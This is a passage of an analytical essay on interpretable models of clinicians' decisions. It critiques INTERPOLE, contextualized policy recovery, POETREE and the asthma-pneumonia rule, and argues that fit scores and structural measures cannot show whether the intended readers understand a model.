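The simulated doctors updated their beliefs and chose their actions using INTERPOLE's own formulas. Recovering their beliefs shows that the fitting procedure works when doctors think the way the model assumes, but it can't show that real doctors think that way.

The researchers also gave the model the true T and η. For the misinformed doctor they gave it the initial belief too, because in training they had run into "invariances" between the initial belief and O. A third doctor might know the true error rates but start out 80% sure that the patient is healthy, which is odds of 4 to 1. Each negative test multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so after two of them the odds are 4 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 9, and the doctor is 90% sure. The misinformed doctor holds the same belief after two negative tests, but for a different reason. Fixing the initial belief at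 50% excludes the confident doctor by assumption. In ADNI nobody could supply the initial belief, so INTERPOLE had to estimate it along with everything else.

Real clinicians seem to make both kinds of error. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) gave 553 primary care practitioners short cases and asked how likely the disease was before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. For a woman with chest pain but no risk factors, the median estimate of heart disease rose from 10% to 70% after a positive stress test. This is a 21-fold increase in the odds, whereas the evidence supports a factor of 2.0 to 2.7. Many practitioners therefore had a badly mistaken O, so it is realistic for INTERPOLE to allow for mistaken beliefs.

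But most of the overestimation came from the starting estimates. The median estimate for pneumonia before any X-ray was 80%, against 25% to 42% in the evidence. The biased simulation therefore held the starting estimate fixed, even though it is what practitioners most often get wrong. One participant told Morgan and colleagues that estimating probabilities "isn't how you do medicine", so some doctors may also have no numerical belief for a model to recover.

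More data would not necessarily solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe behaviour as the product of a reward, which is what a person wants, and a planner, which is how the person turns wants into actions. They prove that even if an observer knows the behaviour perfectly, any reward is compatible with it, given a suitable planner. For example, a doctor who wants patients to recover and chooses well would write the same prescriptions as a doctor who wants them to get worse and always chooses badly.

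Preferring the simplest account doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an account. Reversing both the wants and the planning adds almost nothing to the program, so a doctor who wants to harm patients but fails at it is about as simple an account as a competent doctor who wants to help them. Some of the simplest accounts explain nothing, such as one in which the planning produces the recorded behaviour whatever the doctor wants. An observer has to add an assumption from outside the data, such as that doctors generally want their patients to recover. That assumption is easy to accept, but assumptions about how doctors weigh evidence are much less certain.

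*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) has the investigator choose explicitly which parts of the account to fix and which to estimate. In the paper's simulation, two doctors diagnose a disease after two positive tests when an ideal doctor would wait for three. One overreacts to the evidence, and the other reads it correctly but has a lower threshold for diagnosis. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes perfect rationality, attributed both doctors' early diagnoses to a weaker dislike of mistakes. It estimated the penalty for a wrong diagnosis at 2.7 times the reward for a right one for the doctor who overreacts and 2.6 times for the other, when the true ratio was 3.6. The margins of error were about 0.3, so the estimates did not distinguish the two doctors.

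When Jarrett and colleagues fixed the ratio at 3.6 and estimated the biases, their model distinguished the two. This worked because they knew the correct ratio. If an investigator supplied the wrong costs for a real hospital, clinicians who weighed the costs differently could appear biased.

### A new rule for every visit

Contextualized policy recovery tries to explain decisions without modelling beliefs. Its recurrent network writes new regression weights for each visit:

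weights at visit t = g(history before t)
probability of treatment at visit t = σ(weights × current measurements)

Nobody can read the network g. The function σ converts any number into a probability. A clinician reads the weights for the current visit and sees, for example, that a high temperature raises the probability of antibiotics for this patient today, but the weights may be different tomorrow.

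*Contextualized Policy Recovery* tests this on simulated decisions whose weights are known. In one simulation, 2,000 patients each have nine visits, with one measurement between −1 and 1 at each visit. The weight on the current measurement is four times the previous measurement, and treatment also becomes more likely over time. If the previous measurement was 0.5, the weight is 2, and a current value of 0.8 at the fifth visit gives an 83% chance of treatment. If the previous measurement was −0.5, the weight is −2, and the same value gives 17%. A single regression for all visits would give a weight of about zero, so the measurement would seem not to matter. Contextualized policy recovery found the true weights, with a slight bias at the highest and lowest values.

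Another simulation compares contextualized policy recovery with an ordinary recurrent network. The network has no explicit weights, so the researchers calculated how much its prediction changed when they changed each input slightly, which is a common kind of post hoc explanation. Contextualized policy recovery came closer to both the true treatment probabilities and the true weights. The comparison uses correlation, which reflects whether the recovered and true weights rise and fall together but not whether they are the same size, so weights that were all half their true size would still correlate perfectly.

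These simulations have the same limitation as INTERPOLE's. The simulated decision-maker applies a linear rule whose weights depend on the history, which is what the model assumes. If a real doctor reacts only when fever and a high white cell count occur together, no set of separate weights for the two describes the reasoning correctly, even if the predictions are good.

Even when a model has the correct form, the data can leave its weights undetermined. Haemoglobin and haematocrit both reflect the amount of red blood cells, and in the intensive care data their correlation is above 0.95. When two measurements are this closely correlated, a model can put all the weight on one, all on the other, or half on each, and predict almost the same decisions. A reader would interpret these weightings as three different sets of priorities. The researchers removed haemoglobin, which makes the weight on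 haematocrit more stable, but a reader still can't tell which of the two measurements the doctors looked at.

### When medical knowledge seems to confirm a finding

*Contextualized Policy Recovery* compares its estimated weights with medical literature because there are no true weights for real antibiotic decisions. Some of these comparisons are informative. Fever and a high white cell count are established signs of infection, so readers would have had good reason to distrust the model if it had shown that they made doctors less likely to start antibiotics. The model also shows that high creatinine, a sign of poor kidney function, makes doctors less likely to continue antibiotics, which is directly explained by the damage antibiotics can do to the kidneys.

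Potassium is a harder case. The model associates higher potassium with starting antibiotics, and the paper defends this by noting that electrolyte balance matters in infectious disease. Its specific evidence is about sodium, which has ions that carry the same charge as potassium ions and compete with them, and which is known to be a marker of infection when low. For this, the paper cites *Hyponatremia in Infectious Diseases* (Królicka, Kruczkowska and colleagues, 2020), a review of low sodium in patients with infections.

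Sodium is not one of the model's seven inputs. The argument works only if patients with high potassium also have low sodium, and if doctors start antibiotics in response to either abnormality or to the infection causing them. The paper does not test either condition.

If the model had instead linked low potassium to antibiotics, *Electrolyte imbalance in infectious disease patients at King Abdulaziz Hospital, Jeddah* could have been cited in support. It reports that 17.2% of patients had low potassium at admission and only 0.8% had high potassium. These figures don't show that the weight has the wrong sign, because most of the patients had viral infections and few were like the intensive care patients in MIMIC. But comparing a weight with published findings is a weak check if those findings can be used to support either sign.

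*Linear association between serum potassium levels and 28-day mortality among ICU patients* provides some support for the link between high potassium and low sodium. Among 5,104 people with diabetes and sepsis, average sodium was 136.3 millimoles per litre in those with high potassium, 137.9 in those with normal potassium and 139.5 in those with low potassium. But the high-potassium group also had much worse kidney function, with average creatinine of 3.6 milligrams per decilitre against 2.1 in the normal group. Because every patient had sepsis, the comparison can't show that high potassium is a sign of infection.

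A more ordinary explanation is that high potassium is a sign that a patient is very ill. In *Risk factors and clinical impact of sodium and potassium disorders*, pneumonia patients with high potassium more often had chronic kidney disease and heart failure, and their blood was more acidic. Doctors may start antibiotics because a patient looks very ill, without considering potassium. The model includes creatinine, which should account for part of the effect of kidney function, but it has no measure of blood acidity, heart failure or overall severity.

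Both explanations are consistent with a positive weight, but researchers can test them by adding variables to the model. The weight on potassium should shrink when they add a severity score if potassium stands in for severity, or when they add sodium if the sodium argument is right. Researchers could also ask intensive care doctors to state the expected sign of each weight before seeing the results, so that an unexpected sign would count as evidence against the model.

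Jarrett and colleagues use background knowledge in a similar way. Their model measures optimism, which is how far a clinician's view of the disease and the tests departs from neutral in a hopeful direction. In ADNI they find less optimism for women, for patients over 75 and for carriers of a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease, and they note that this agrees with medical knowledge of risk factors. Optimism is the reciprocal of the number they estimate, which is 3.86 for all patients, 601.74 for carriers, 920.70 for women and 2,265.30 for the over-75s. Optimism is therefore about 0.26 overall and below 0.002 in each of the three groups, so the groups barely differ from one another even though their estimates are far apart. The difference between these groups and the overall figure may be real, but the patients' higher risk doesn't establish whether clinicians' beliefs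 or the study's scan schedule produced it.

### Effective behaviour and real reasons

Hüyük and colleagues anticipate the objection that INTERPOLE may not capture what doctors actually think. They write that the model "does not claim to identify the *real* intentions of an agent" but describes how the agent is "effectively" behaving. Jarrett and colleagues likewise call their estimates an "as-if" interpretation and deny describing processes in a clinician's head.

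This position is reasonable for some purposes. A hospital can fit the same model to two wards and see whether one orders scans at a lower level of apparent concern, which is useful even if no doctor thinks in probabilities. The display may also help clinicians discuss a case. Hüyük and colleagues surveyed nine clinicians about it, but clinicians can like a display even if the beliefs it shows are wrong.

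But if the aim is only to describe effective behaviour, the hasty doctor and the misinformed doctor are equally good descriptions of somebody who stops after two negative tests. It would then hardly matter that INTERPOLE correctly found a border of 90% instead of 70%. Hüyük and colleagues present that result as evidence that their model finds the correct explanation, which makes sense only if the model is meant to recover a doctor's actual beliefs. The label "belated diagnosis" has the same problem, because it implies that a clinician had reason to order a scan and did not.

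The concession also limits what a hospital can do with the model. An as-if account can predict decisions as long as conditions stay the same. If the hospital teaches doctors the test's true error rates or changes the test's price, the result depends on why doctors behaved as they did. Teaching the error rates could help distinguish the explanations, since the misinformed doctor would respond and the hasty doctor would not. An easier check would be to ask clinicians for a probability whenever they order a scan, as Morgan and colleagues did with written cases, and compare their answers with the model's estimates of their beliefs from the same visits.

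## Deciding who must understand the model and what they need to know

To judge whether a model of clinicians' decisions is understandable, we need to know who will read it and why. Matsson and colleagues relied on this idea when they compared models only on fit, but they stated it in a single clause. The full argument is sound, but it supports a narrower conclusion than people may want to draw.

### The argument from domain knowledge

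1. To understand a rule well enough to use it, a reader has to know what its variables mean, which relations between them to expect, and what decision the rule is for.
2. Readers differ in this knowledge, especially across medical specialties.
3. A fit score depends only on the model's probabilities and the recorded actions, so it is the same whoever reads the model.
4. Therefore, a fit score cannot show how well a particular reader would understand the model.

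The claim most open to dispute is that readers need specialist knowledge to understand a rule. The claim about fit scores is true by definition, and a surgeon and a rheumatologist clearly know different things.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that interpretability is specific to a domain and so cannot have an all-purpose definition. Researchers make a model interpretable by restricting its form, and they need domain expertise to choose the restriction. For example, they might require that the predicted risk never falls as a measurement rises. This is sensible for age but would be a mistake for white blood cell count, because very low and very high counts can both accompany a severe infection.

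Lipton (2017), in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, complains that researchers constantly cite doctors' need for explanations but seldom ask doctors what they want. Doctors' answers matter because "interpretable" can mean several things. A linear model is interpretable in the sense that it is simple, but it doesn't explain what its predictions depend on in the real world. Nobody can inspect a human expert's calculations, but the expert can explain a decision by describing how the world works.

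Rudin and Lipton offer arguments, not experiments with readers. A real case from the 1990s further supports their position, because an easy-to-read model contained a rule that only someone with medical knowledge could recognize as dangerous.

### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. The most accurate models were neural networks, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. Another method produced readable rules, including one that said patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients.

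The pattern was real. Doctors considered patients with asthma to be at high risk and usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that their death rate was lower than the general population's. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

A test of accuracy would favour the rule. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die without intensive care, that 5% die with it, and that all of them receive it. The records then show a death rate of 5%. A model that predicts 5% for these patients has a Brier score of 0.0475, while a model that predicts the 20% risk without intensive care scores 0.07, which is worse. Testing on more patients from the same hospitals would only confirm this result. But if a hospital relied on the 5% prediction and sent these patients home, four times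 as many would die as the model predicted.

A doctor could see the problem by combining three facts. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so a rule that links it to lower risk is surprising. Hospitals treat pneumonia patients with asthma aggressively, which explains the lower risk. But the model was intended to help decide who should receive hospital care, so its predictions could not assume that patients would receive it.

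The same rule would be fine for another purpose. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) describes a pneumonia model with this pattern as good for health insurers but in need of repair before anyone uses it to make treatment decisions. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care, which for people with asthma includes treatment in the intensive care unit.

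The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They knew ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma variable, but they couldn't tell what other dangerous patterns the networks contained. They chose logistic regression despite its lower accuracy because they could correct the weight on asthma directly.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, of whom about 11% died. They used a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions:

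log odds of death = baseline + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j)

Each f_j is a curve showing how one variable changes the risk, and each f_ij is a coloured map for a pair of variables. To get a prediction, a reader looks up the patient's values on every graph and adds the results. An increase of 1 in the total multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7. The model has 56 graphs. Making it readable did not reduce its accuracy, as its AUROC is 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and 0.843 for logistic regression.

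The asthma pattern appeared again, along with lower risks for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also receive earlier or more aggressive care. A reader without medical training would have no reason to pick out these graphs from the other 53.

Interpreting some graphs also requires knowledge of the database. Most patients have a recorded blood urea nitrogen level of 0, which means that nobody ordered the test or that staff assumed the result was normal. The model links 0 to lower risk, probably because doctors don't order the test for patients who look well. Similarly, 91% of patients have a recorded heart rate of 0, and there are no values between 40 and 120. Even a lung specialist could misread both graphs without having worked with these records.

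Medical knowledge is a limited safeguard because experts notice rules that look wrong but may accept wrong rules that look plausible. For example, published findings could have supported the potassium weight in either direction. Known errors can also be hard to fix. Setting the asthma graph to zero gives patients with asthma the same predicted risk as otherwise identical patients without it, which is still too low if asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The records don't contain the true risk, and Caruana notes that collecting the right data would be unethical because doctors would have to withhold care.

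A policy model fitted in the same hospitals would presumably show that asthma makes intensive care more likely. Doctors would not be surprised by that, and it would help them explain the strange rule in the mortality model.

### Domain knowledge can also improve performance

In the asthma case, medical knowledge made a model safer but lowered its score on the records. *Learning Explainable Treatment Policies with Clinician-Informed Representations* (Ferstad, Fox and colleagues, 2024) found that such knowledge can also improve performance, in a study of 281 young people with type 1 diabetes.

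The patients wore sensors that measured their glucose every five minutes. Clinicians reviewed the data regularly and sent some patients messages, such as advice to take more insulin before dinner. Because clinicians can't contact everybody, the researchers wanted a policy for choosing which patients to message and what about. They measured success by comparing time in range, the share of readings between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre, in the week after a message with the week before.

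Two weeks of readings amount to 4,032 numbers per patient, far too many to use directly with so few patients. The researchers compared two ways of condensing them:

| | Black-box version | Clinician-informed version |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose readings | A few numbers without evident meaning, produced by an algorithm | Measures that clinicians already use, such as time in range and average glucose |
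| Messages | Four groups of similar text, found by an algorithm | Four types: about high glucose, low glucose, both, or something else |

They used 91 patients to train the policies, 95 to choose the best one and 95 to test it. For each policy, they estimated the average benefit if clinicians messaged the quarter of patients it ranked highest. The best policy used clinician-informed versions of both the readings and the messages. Its estimated benefit was 6.6 percentage points of time in range (95% confidence interval 5.6 to 7.6), or roughly an extra hour and a half per day. Most policies that used black-box versions did no better than messaging patients at random. The short list of clinical measures that clinicians saw on their dashboard worked better than the full list.

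The best policy also made more medical sense. It prioritised patients with less time in range, a larger recent drop, higher average glucose or no insulin pump, as clinical guidance would suggest. Policies built from the black-box versions favoured patients with more time in range and lower average glucose, who probably needed help least.

The evidence about interpretability is weaker than the evidence about performance, because Ferstad and colleagues themselves compared the policies with guidelines and did not ask clinicians to read the policies. They estimated the benefit from past records. Clinicians tend to message patients whose control has just worsened, and many of those patients would have improved anyway. The researchers adjusted for the information on the clinicians' dashboard but couldn't adjust for everything a clinician might have known. The training set had only 91 patients,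 and the black-box method for grouping messages might perform as well with more data.

Even so, the same choice of variables appears to have improved both performance and readability, so the two are not independent. Rudin describes a similar link in a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but interpreting the results helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about it. Correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

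The argument from domain knowledge still holds, because it concludes only that measuring fit doesn't measure interpretability. Tall people tend to weigh more than short people, but a bathroom scale doesn't measure height. The diabetes study rules out the stronger claim that a researcher can improve either fit or interpretability without affecting the other.

### Counting leaves instead of asking readers

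The main objection to the argument is that researchers can measure interpretability without consulting experts. They can measure a model's size, its sparsity (how few variables it uses) or its simulatability, meaning whether a person can work out the output by hand in reasonable time. Rudin, despite insisting that interpretability is specific to a domain, describes a method that builds size into the choice of model by minimising this quantity:

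share of cases misclassified + λ × size

The number λ is the amount of accuracy that researchers will give up to make the model one unit smaller. Each tree's total is its error rate plus λ times its number of leaves, and a lower total is better. Suppose a tree with 8 leaves misclassifies 12% of cases and a tree with 12 leaves misclassifies 9%. If λ is 0.01, the totals are 0.20 and 0.21, so researchers would choose the smaller tree. If λ is 0.005, the totals are 0.16 and 0.15, so they would choose the larger one. The calculation doesn't require a doctor, but somebody has to choose λ, and that choice depends on who will read the tree.

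Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, include such measures in their three levels of evaluation but limit their role. The examples in the table apply these levels to a model of arthritis treatment.

| Level | Participants | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Domain experts | The real task or a close version of it | Rheumatologists review patients with the model's help, and researchers count the errors they catch |
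| Human-grounded | Often lay people | A simplified task | Volunteers read a tree and say which drug it predicts for an invented patient |
| Functionally grounded | None | A formal measure that stands in for interpretability | A program counts the leaves |

Experiments with experts give the most direct evidence but are slow and expensive. Simplified tasks are cheaper and suit general questions, such as which kinds of explanation people can follow under time pressure. Participants might predict a model's output or say what change in a patient would alter it. Lay volunteers could do both tasks with an arthritis decision tree, but their results would not show whether a rheumatologist would notice that the tree has no branch for cancer.

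Doshi-Velez and Kim say formal measures are most appropriate after experiments with people have shown that a type of model is interpretable, but may also be reasonable when a method is immature or experiments on people would be unethical. One of their examples of this "functionally grounded" evaluation is showing that a model already proven interpretable now predicts better. Matsson and colleagues' comparison comes close to this, but it would first need evidence from experiments with readers. A finding that people can follow a small tree wouldn't automatically apply to a tree with around 30 leaves.

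### Policies written out as programs

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) have developed the objection furthest, in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. They wanted to compare the simulatability of different types of policy without paying for a study with people each time.

They trained simpler policies to imitate neural networks that already performed well on control tasks and video games. In one method, the simpler policy plays the game while the network supplies the action it would have taken in each situation. The researchers then retrain the simpler policy on those actions and repeat the process. They produced about 40,000 policies, including linear formulas, decision trees and small neural networks.

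They then converted policies into plain programs, with every calculation written out in order. They used the time each program took to choose an action as a proxy for the effort of working out one action by hand, and the program's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy. A large tree can do well on time and badly on size, because choosing an action requires following only one path.

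Writing out the calculations was essential because otherwise policies of the same type got almost the same score however many parameters they had, which contradicted earlier studies in which people found model size important. With the calculations written out, the results broadly agreed with those studies. Kohler and colleagues also found that no type of policy offered the best compromise between performance and interpretability on every task, so researchers can't choose trees without an evaluation.

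This is a careful way to compare how much work different policies require. But nobody read the 40,000 policies, and none of them came from medicine. One of the paper's own examples shows what the measurements leave out. The program has two inputs, s[0] and s[1], and calculates a sum for each of three actions:

| | Action 0 | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply s[0] by | 0.969 | −0.205 | −0.763 |
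| Multiply s[1] by | −30.830 | 22.592 | 8.237 |
| Add the two results and | 0.575 | −0.63 | 0.054 |

The program then chooses the action with the largest sum. If the inputs are −0.5 and 0.02, the sums are about −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so it chooses action 2. If the second input changes to −0.02, the sums are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, and it chooses action 0.

Anyone with a calculator can do this without knowing what the program is for. The program controls a car in a valley, with an engine too weak to drive straight up the hill. The inputs are the car's position and velocity; action 0 pushes left and action 2 pushes right. In both cases, the program pushes the car in the direction it is already rolling, which makes it swing higher. Replacing "s[1]" with "velocity" would help a reader see this, but it would lengthen the program and so worsen its score for size.

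### Easy to follow and still not understood

The asthma rule has the same problem, but the consequences are far more serious. It has one condition and one conclusion, so hardly any rule could score better on size, sparsity or simulatability. A reader without medical knowledge could apply it correctly to every patient without suspecting that it was dangerous.

People are more likely to apply a rule without understanding it when its variables are unfamiliar. *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026) notes that a neural network may recommend a dose without explaining the role of factors such as glucose trend and "insulin on board", which is insulin from earlier doses that is still active. Suppose a rule withholds insulin when there are more than three units on board and glucose is falling. A medical student could apply it by reading two numbers from a screen.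 A diabetes nurse would also understand that the rule stops doses from building up and pushing glucose too low, and would know when to question it, for instance if the patient had just started a large meal.

Even a model's size depends partly on the reader. Rudin cites the estimate that people can handle seven things at once, give or take two. But what counts as one thing varies, because expertise changes how people group information, as Doshi-Velez and Kim point out. A tree that names five TNF inhibitors gives most readers five things to remember, while a rheumatologist may see one class of drug. Doshi-Velez and Kim also suggest that experts may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms what they know to a smaller, more opaque one. If so, the smallest model could be harder for its intended users to understand than a larger one.

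A defender of structural measures could reply that the argument from domain knowledge confuses understanding a model with understanding medicine. Rudin similarly distinguishes explaining how a model works from explaining how the world works. If interpretability means only understanding how a model works, then size and simulatability capture much of it, and the argument from domain knowledge is much weaker. That understanding is enough for some jobs, such as that of a clerk who adds up a risk score by hand and needs only to get the sum right.

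People usually read a clinical policy model to write a guideline, catch a bad prediction or find a missing confounder, and each of these requires comparing the model with medical knowledge. Structural measures can rule out models that would take too long to read, but they can't show whether a reader can make that comparison.

### Two readers of one antibiotic model

An evaluator therefore needs a description of the reader before choosing a test. *Explanation from Specification* (2020) proposes finding out users' expertise and needs as a separate step, and then designing the method around the answers. Suppose a hospital plans to model when its doctors start antibiotics, and that both its ward doctors and a guideline committee will use the model. The hospital might write these specifications:

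| | Ward doctor | Guideline committee |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | A doctor who treats infections every week but has little training in statistics | Infection specialists, a pharmacist, a nurse, a statistician and a patient representative |
| Purpose | To decide whether the prediction for one patient is reasonable | To decide which common prescribing patterns should become recommendations |
| What to understand | The facts about this patient that raised or lowered the probability | When doctors start antibiotics across all patients, including unusual groups |
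| Vocabulary | Bedside measurements in their usual units, with no database codes or log odds | The same measurements, plus exact definitions, the meaning of missing values and the number of patients behind each pattern |
| Time available | Two minutes | Two half-day meetings |
| Sign of success | Spots a mistyped temperature and names a relevant fact that the model lacks | Predicts what the model does for a new group of patients and identifies patterns that shouldn't become recommendations |

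The doctor's most important contribution may be information that the model doesn't have. If the patient has just had a positive blood culture and the model has no variable for cultures, the doctor can easily explain a low probability of antibiotics and safely ignore it. The display therefore has to show which variables the model uses, even if that leaves less room for the calculation.

A common choice isn't necessarily a good one, so the committee would have to separate sound practice from local habit if it turned clinicians' most frequent choices into recommendations, as Matsson and colleagues propose. If only the infection specialists understand the model, the other members are voting on the specialists' opinion of it. The hospital should therefore check that the patient representative can follow the model's main patterns too.

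These specifications affect the choice of model. A tree with 30 leaves could suit both the doctor, who needs to follow only one path, and the committee, which could discuss every leaf in five hours at ten minutes each. Contextualized policy recovery, which produces new weights for every visit, might suit the doctor, but the committee would have no single set of weights to discuss.

What the committee needs to understand also affects how the hospital prepares the data. In the pneumonia records, a heart rate of 0 could mean that nobody had measured it. If the hospital's antibiotic records use the same convention, the committee will need a separate category for missing values, which the hospital has to create before fitting the model.

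## Asking clinicians which models they understand

Hüyük and colleagues tried to find out whether clinicians understood their policy model, INTERPOLE, by showing it to them and asking. Pace and colleagues did the same with POETREE, their recurrent decision tree. The clinicians' answers favoured both models, but they reported only which display they preferred or how well they felt they understood it. Neither study tested whether the clinicians had understood the model correctly.

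### Nine clinicians and a triangle

Hüyük and colleagues consulted nine clinicians in the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and China. A short presentation introduced the ADNI records, the decision to order an MRI scan, and the ideas of beliefs, rewards and borders between actions. The researchers did not say which displays came from their own method, so the clinicians could not favour it out of politeness.

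The researchers then stated two hypotheses and asked the clinicians which display expressed each one most readily. For one hypothesis, about a patient whose diagnosis became clearer after a scan, they could choose the latest visit alone, the full record of visits, or the path of beliefs INTERPOLE had inferred, drawn across its triangle of normal functioning, mild impairment and dementia. All nine clinicians chose the path of beliefs.

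The other hypothesis was about when doctors order scans in general. The clinicians chose between INTERPOLE's borders, drawn on the same triangle, and a reward function, which gives a value for each action in each condition. Seven chose the borders.

If nine people chose at random between borders and rewards, the probability that seven or more chose borders would be about 9% (36 + 9 + 1 = 46 of 512 equally likely outcomes). That probability doubles to 18% if an equally lopsided vote for rewards would also have counted as a finding. The vote for the triangle over the raw history is much stronger evidence, because nine people choosing at random among three options would all pick the triangle only once in about 20,000 surveys.

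That vote may still have little to do with beliefs. Judging from the comments, the triangle was a diagram and the alternatives were tables, and one clinician wrote, "I always prefer pictures to tables". Another pointed out that only the triangle included an interpretation of the test results. The clinicians had to say which display best expressed the researchers' conclusion, which the triangle already showed but readers had to work out from the visit records.

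### Liking, understanding and agreeing

A clinician who voted for INTERPOLE both times gave the most informative answer. The clinician explained that MRI is not accurate enough to add as a test for early dementia, and that guidelines recommend it to rule out other causes of the symptoms, including some that need surgery. In the example, worsening dementia ratings had made the diagnosis apparent. The clinician called the hypothesis "false", said the triangle expressed it best, and added, "I really like the triangles".

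The survey counts this as support for INTERPOLE, and it does express a preference for the model. But it is also a medical judgement that raises a serious objection, which applies to more than this one example. INTERPOLE has three possible conditions, none of which is a brain tumour. A scan that rules out a tumour may hardly change the inferred beliefs about those three, so the model could class it as unnecessary. Some of the 19% of scans that Hüyük and colleagues flagged as possibly unnecessary may have been of this kind.

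Three other clinicians chose INTERPOLE's display for both hypotheses but weren't sure how to read it. One didn't know how INTERPOLE computed the dots. Another asked where the border came from and whether it always had to be parallel to a side of the triangle. The third couldn't interpret the scale along the sides. A reader with these gaps in understanding can see a patient's path moving towards dementia but can't tell a belief of 70% from one of 90%, which is all that distinguished the hasty doctor from the misinformed one.

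Another clinician thought the triangle was the clearest illustration but conveyed the least data. This clinician also worried that the edge between normal functioning and dementia suggests that patients move directly from one to the other, when they usually pass through mild impairment first.

Studies should ask clinicians separately which display they prefer, how they interpret it, and whether what it shows is medically correct. A clinician may prefer a display but misread it, or understand it but disagree with what it shows. People may also perform worse with the explanation they prefer. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), a non-medical study of 30 people, participants preferred explanations in words to decision trees but made more consecutive mistakes when given the verbal ones.

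### A tree that changes with the patient's history

Pace and colleagues wanted a model that resembled the flow charts in clinical guidelines. Their model, POETREE, applies the same decision tree at every visit. Unlike an ordinary tree that uses only the current visit, this one also uses a summary of the patient's history, which for ADNI is a list of eight numbers. The leaf that a patient reaches gives the probability of a scan, a forecast of the next visit's observations, and a new summary for the tree to use at that visit.

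At each split, the patient has a probability of going right:

p(right) = σ(b + w_h · h + w_z · z)

Here h is the history summary, z is the current observations, and the model learns b and the weights w. The function σ again converts any number into a probability. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of reaching its leaf, and the model bases its prediction on the most probable leaf. Training starts with a small tree and splits one leaf at a time, keeping a split only if it improves results on validation data.

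A tree in which every split weighs every input is hard to follow, so Pace and colleagues simplify it after training. They add the history's contribution to b, which gives a single number b′ for the visit. At each split, they then keep only the observation with the largest weight, which turns the split into a threshold. They also remove branches that patients rarely reach.

Suppose a split gives a weight of 2 to the dementia rating (0 for normal, 0.5 for questionable, 1 for severe) and a weight of 0.8 to a small hippocampus (1 if present), and b′ is −1.2 at this visit. For a patient with a questionable rating and a small hippocampus, the sum is −1.2 + 1.0 + 0.8 = 0.6, so the full tree sends the patient right with a probability of 65%. The simplified tree leaves out the hippocampus and sends patients right only if their rating is above 1.2/2, or 0.6. This patient's rating is 0.5, so it sends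 the patient left.

If the history raises b′ to −0.4 at the next visit, the threshold falls to 0.2 and both versions send the same patient to the right branch. A clinician can see that the threshold has moved, which is how the tree adapts to the patient, but the reason for the move is encoded in eight numbers with no evident meaning. The clinicians in the survey liked the idea of one tree leading to the next but saw the history summary as a limitation.

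### Five clinicians' scores

Pace and colleagues asked five practising UK clinicians of differing seniority to score, out of ten, how well they could understand each model's decision-making process. These clinicians did not know which model the researchers had proposed either. The last column of the table gives the difference between each model's rank on the clinicians' score and its rank on AUROC.

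| Model | Score out of ten | AUROC on ADNI | Difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static decision tree | 9.3 | 0.53 | 2 |
| POETREE | 8.3 | 0.62 | 1 |
| INTERPOLE | 7.3 | 0.44 | 1 |
| Recurrent network | 0.3 | 0.59 | 2 |

None of the averages in the table, including 9.3, can come from five whole-number scores, because those always average to a multiple of 0.2. Either some clinicians used half points or not all five scored every model.

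The static tree, which uses only the current visit, has the highest score even though it predicts scans barely better than guessing. It may be easy to understand because it leaves out most of what influences the decision, so a clinician could follow every branch and learn almost nothing about why doctors ordered scans. The question was also ambiguous, since "the decision-making process" could mean the model's calculation or the doctors' reasoning.

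The network's score of 0.3 depends heavily on how the researchers presented the network. The clinicians saw a table that represented the patient's history at each visit as eight numbers, such as +0.5, −0.5 and +1.0, which nobody could be expected to understand. Pace and colleagues had also analysed which inputs most influenced the network. Clinicians might have given a display of that analysis a higher score, whether or not it accurately described the network.

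Spearman's rank correlation measures how far two rankings agree. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

The squared rank differences for the four models add up to 4 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 10, so the rank correlation is 1 − 60/60 = 0. In this table, a model's rank on fit does not help predict its rank on the clinicians' score.

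That correlation of zero is unreliable. INTERPOLE's AUROC of 0.44 is worse than guessing, and Hüyük and colleagues had reported 0.60 for the same task. The two papers agree closely on the other methods they share (the recurrent network has 0.61 in one and 0.59 in the other), so the gap probably comes from how Pace and colleagues fitted INTERPOLE. Replacing 0.44 with 0.60 changes the correlation to −0.2. *Contextualized Policy Recovery* reports 0.72 for a recurrent network on slightly fewer ADNI patients. If that figure also replaces the 0.59 in the table, the correlation drops to −0.8.

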